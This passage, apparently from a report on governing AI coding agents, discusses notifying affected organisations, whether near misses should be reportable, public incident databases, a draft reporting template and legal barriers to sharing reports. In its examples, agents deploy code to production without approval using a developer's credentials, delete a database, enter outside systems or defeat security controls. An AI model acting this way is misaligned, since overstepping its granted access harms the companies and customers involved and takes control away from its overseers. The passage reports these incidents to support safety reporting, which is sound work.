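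Waiting can be reasonable if the facts are very uncertain, because a false alarm wastes the other organisation's time. But that organisation may lose evidence during the delay. If it deletes access logs after 60 days, its logs from 18 June would have been gone by the time of such a notice. An early warning would have let it save the logs, change passwords and look for other visits.

A first notice to an affected organisation can be quite short. It should contain:

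- the system the agent reached, and when
- the account and network address it used
- what it is known to have read, copied or changed
- whether it could still get in
- what is still unknown
- someone to contact at any hour

The notice doesn't need to explain why the agent acted as it did. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the company whose agent caused the harm may hold the main record of what happened, so the notice should also promise to preserve that record.

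Deciding in advance who can send the notice also helps. An engineer may understand an event within an hour and then wait weeks for lawyers and managers to agree on the wording. A company could let its incident lead send a factual notice without further approval, and have lawyers review only the later explanation.

### Should near misses be reportable?

Most near misses trigger none of the AI-specific duties. The renewal-price deployment, for example, didn't harm or deceive anyone and involved no high-risk system. Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate about whether this should change, and cite a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to require reports of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity.

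Supporters argue that regulators would see problems earlier, because events that look trivial to each company can add up to something serious. If 200 companies each found that the same deployment tool treated a staging approval as permission for production, a regulator could press the tool's maker to fix it for everyone. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. Early detection is difficult if reports arrive only after serious harm.

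The main objection is the burden on companies and regulators. If 1,000 companies each reported nine near misses a month, they would file about as many reports in a year as NASA's aviation scheme received in 2023, and someone would have to read them. Voluntary reporting could also suffer. In American aviation, nobody filed reports while the regulator that could punish pilots was collecting them.

A general duty to report near misses would also give some companies a reason to look less hard for them. A company that compares deployments with approvals every day will find more near misses than a company that never checks, so it would have more to report and might look less safe.

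A narrower duty would avoid much of this. A law could require reports when an agent deliberately defeats a security control or enters an outside organisation's system, even if no harm follows. Such events should be rare enough for a regulator to read every report, and outsiders have the most reason to want to know about them. Reporting the renewal-price deployment would stay voluntary. The Cyber Resilience Act already lets companies voluntarily report near misses that could have affected a product's security, and doing so creates no new duties for them.

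### What public databases collect

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor depend on public information. The database also accepts reports from the public and ranks its most active submitters to encourage more reports. AIAAIC, another public repository, includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

Public incident databases are useful for finding earlier, similar cases. A reviewer investigating why an agent deleted a database can read what other companies said publicly about similar deletions. These sources are poor for estimating how often agents fail, because journalists mostly cover dramatic events and nobody records how many sessions go well.

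Public databases also rarely contain the evidence reviewers need most. Ezell and colleagues explain that sensitive material such as reasoning traces is usually missing because submission is voluntary. The agent's trajectory belongs to the company or its vendor and may include passwords, customers' data or unreleased code. The agent's permissions are also hard to find. A newspaper can report that an agent deleted a database, but only someone with access to the account's settings can establish what else its credentials allowed.

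Entries are also classified unevenly. The AI Incident Database offers several ways to classify an event, such as by its technical cause or by the harm it did. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database, so a search by category will miss relevant cases. Searching for the name of a tool or command is probably more reliable.

The researchers also examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that six clearly described a channel for outside reports. The others may have channels that those policies don't mention. A company should tell its model's developer about a serious event even if the developer's policy describes no channel, because the developer may be the only party that can see the same behaviour at other customers.

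### A proposed reporting template

Sidhu and colleagues drafted their own template to make reports more consistent. It covers the model and its version, how people were using the system, its level of autonomy, the tools connected to it, who was affected, and the suspected contributing factors. Other organisations could export the reports and analyse them with their own categories.

The template improves on press coverage, but it fits coding agents rather poorly. Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and content generation but not software development, so a coding agent would have to go under "other". Its list of harms that occurred has no "none" option, which a near miss would need. It has a field for when somebody detected the event but not for how. Nobody has published a trial of the template, so it is unclear how long it would take to fill in.

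A company could adapt the template by adding four fields from its internal near-miss form: what a person had approved, the worst credible harm, what stopped the harm, and how the event came to light. The company should also list the agent's permissions and say where the trajectory is stored, so that a public report can refer to sensitive evidence without including it.

Shared reports would also need a rule for counting repeats. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In its first disclosure, Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents, but another company might have counted six. Reports should give the number of runs as well as the number of incidents.

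### Sharing near misses between companies

Eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway customer posted on Railway's support forum about a deletion made by the same call. The post was public, but PocketOS had no particular reason to read it. Like the airline crew that narrowly missed the mountain before TWA 514 hit it, the customer had found a hazard that others didn't hear about in time.

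The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement does not cover companies that only use coding agents, although they see most of the everyday mistakes.

Several legal fears limit wider sharing:

- **Lawsuits.** A customer who later suffers a similar loss could use an old near-miss report as proof that the company knew about the danger.
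- **Loss of legal privilege.** Courts may protect a review done for a company's lawyers, but sharing it with other companies can end that protection.
- **Competition law.** Rivals that meet regularly to exchange internal information may attract a regulator's attention.
- **Confidentiality.** The records may contain information that the company has promised its customers to keep secret.

Companies can reduce competition law concerns by sharing only technical failures, not prices or plans, and can help protect confidentiality by removing names and customer data. The fear of lawsuits is harder to remove because reports may contain real evidence that an injured customer has a fair claim to see.

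American law only partly protects companies that share incident reports. A 2015 statute shields them from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share information about cyber threats, but Congress wrote it with attackers in mind, and it isn't clear that an agent deploying code without approval counts as a cyber threat. Congress also let the statute lapse for several weeks in late 2025.

A 2005 American healthcare law is a closer model. It lets hospitals send error reports to approved patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't order the release of those reports. The protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. A similar law for AI agents could protect near-miss reports and their analysis, while leaving the trajectory and deployment log available to a court.

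Companies can share the basic facts without waiting for such a law. An independent body could publish an entry like this: "An agent asked to prepare a change deployed it to production using a developer's credentials. No control stopped the deployment. A colleague found the change by chance the next day. The company now gives agents separate credentials that can't deploy." The entry contains no names or customer data, but another company could use it right away to check its own agents' permissions.
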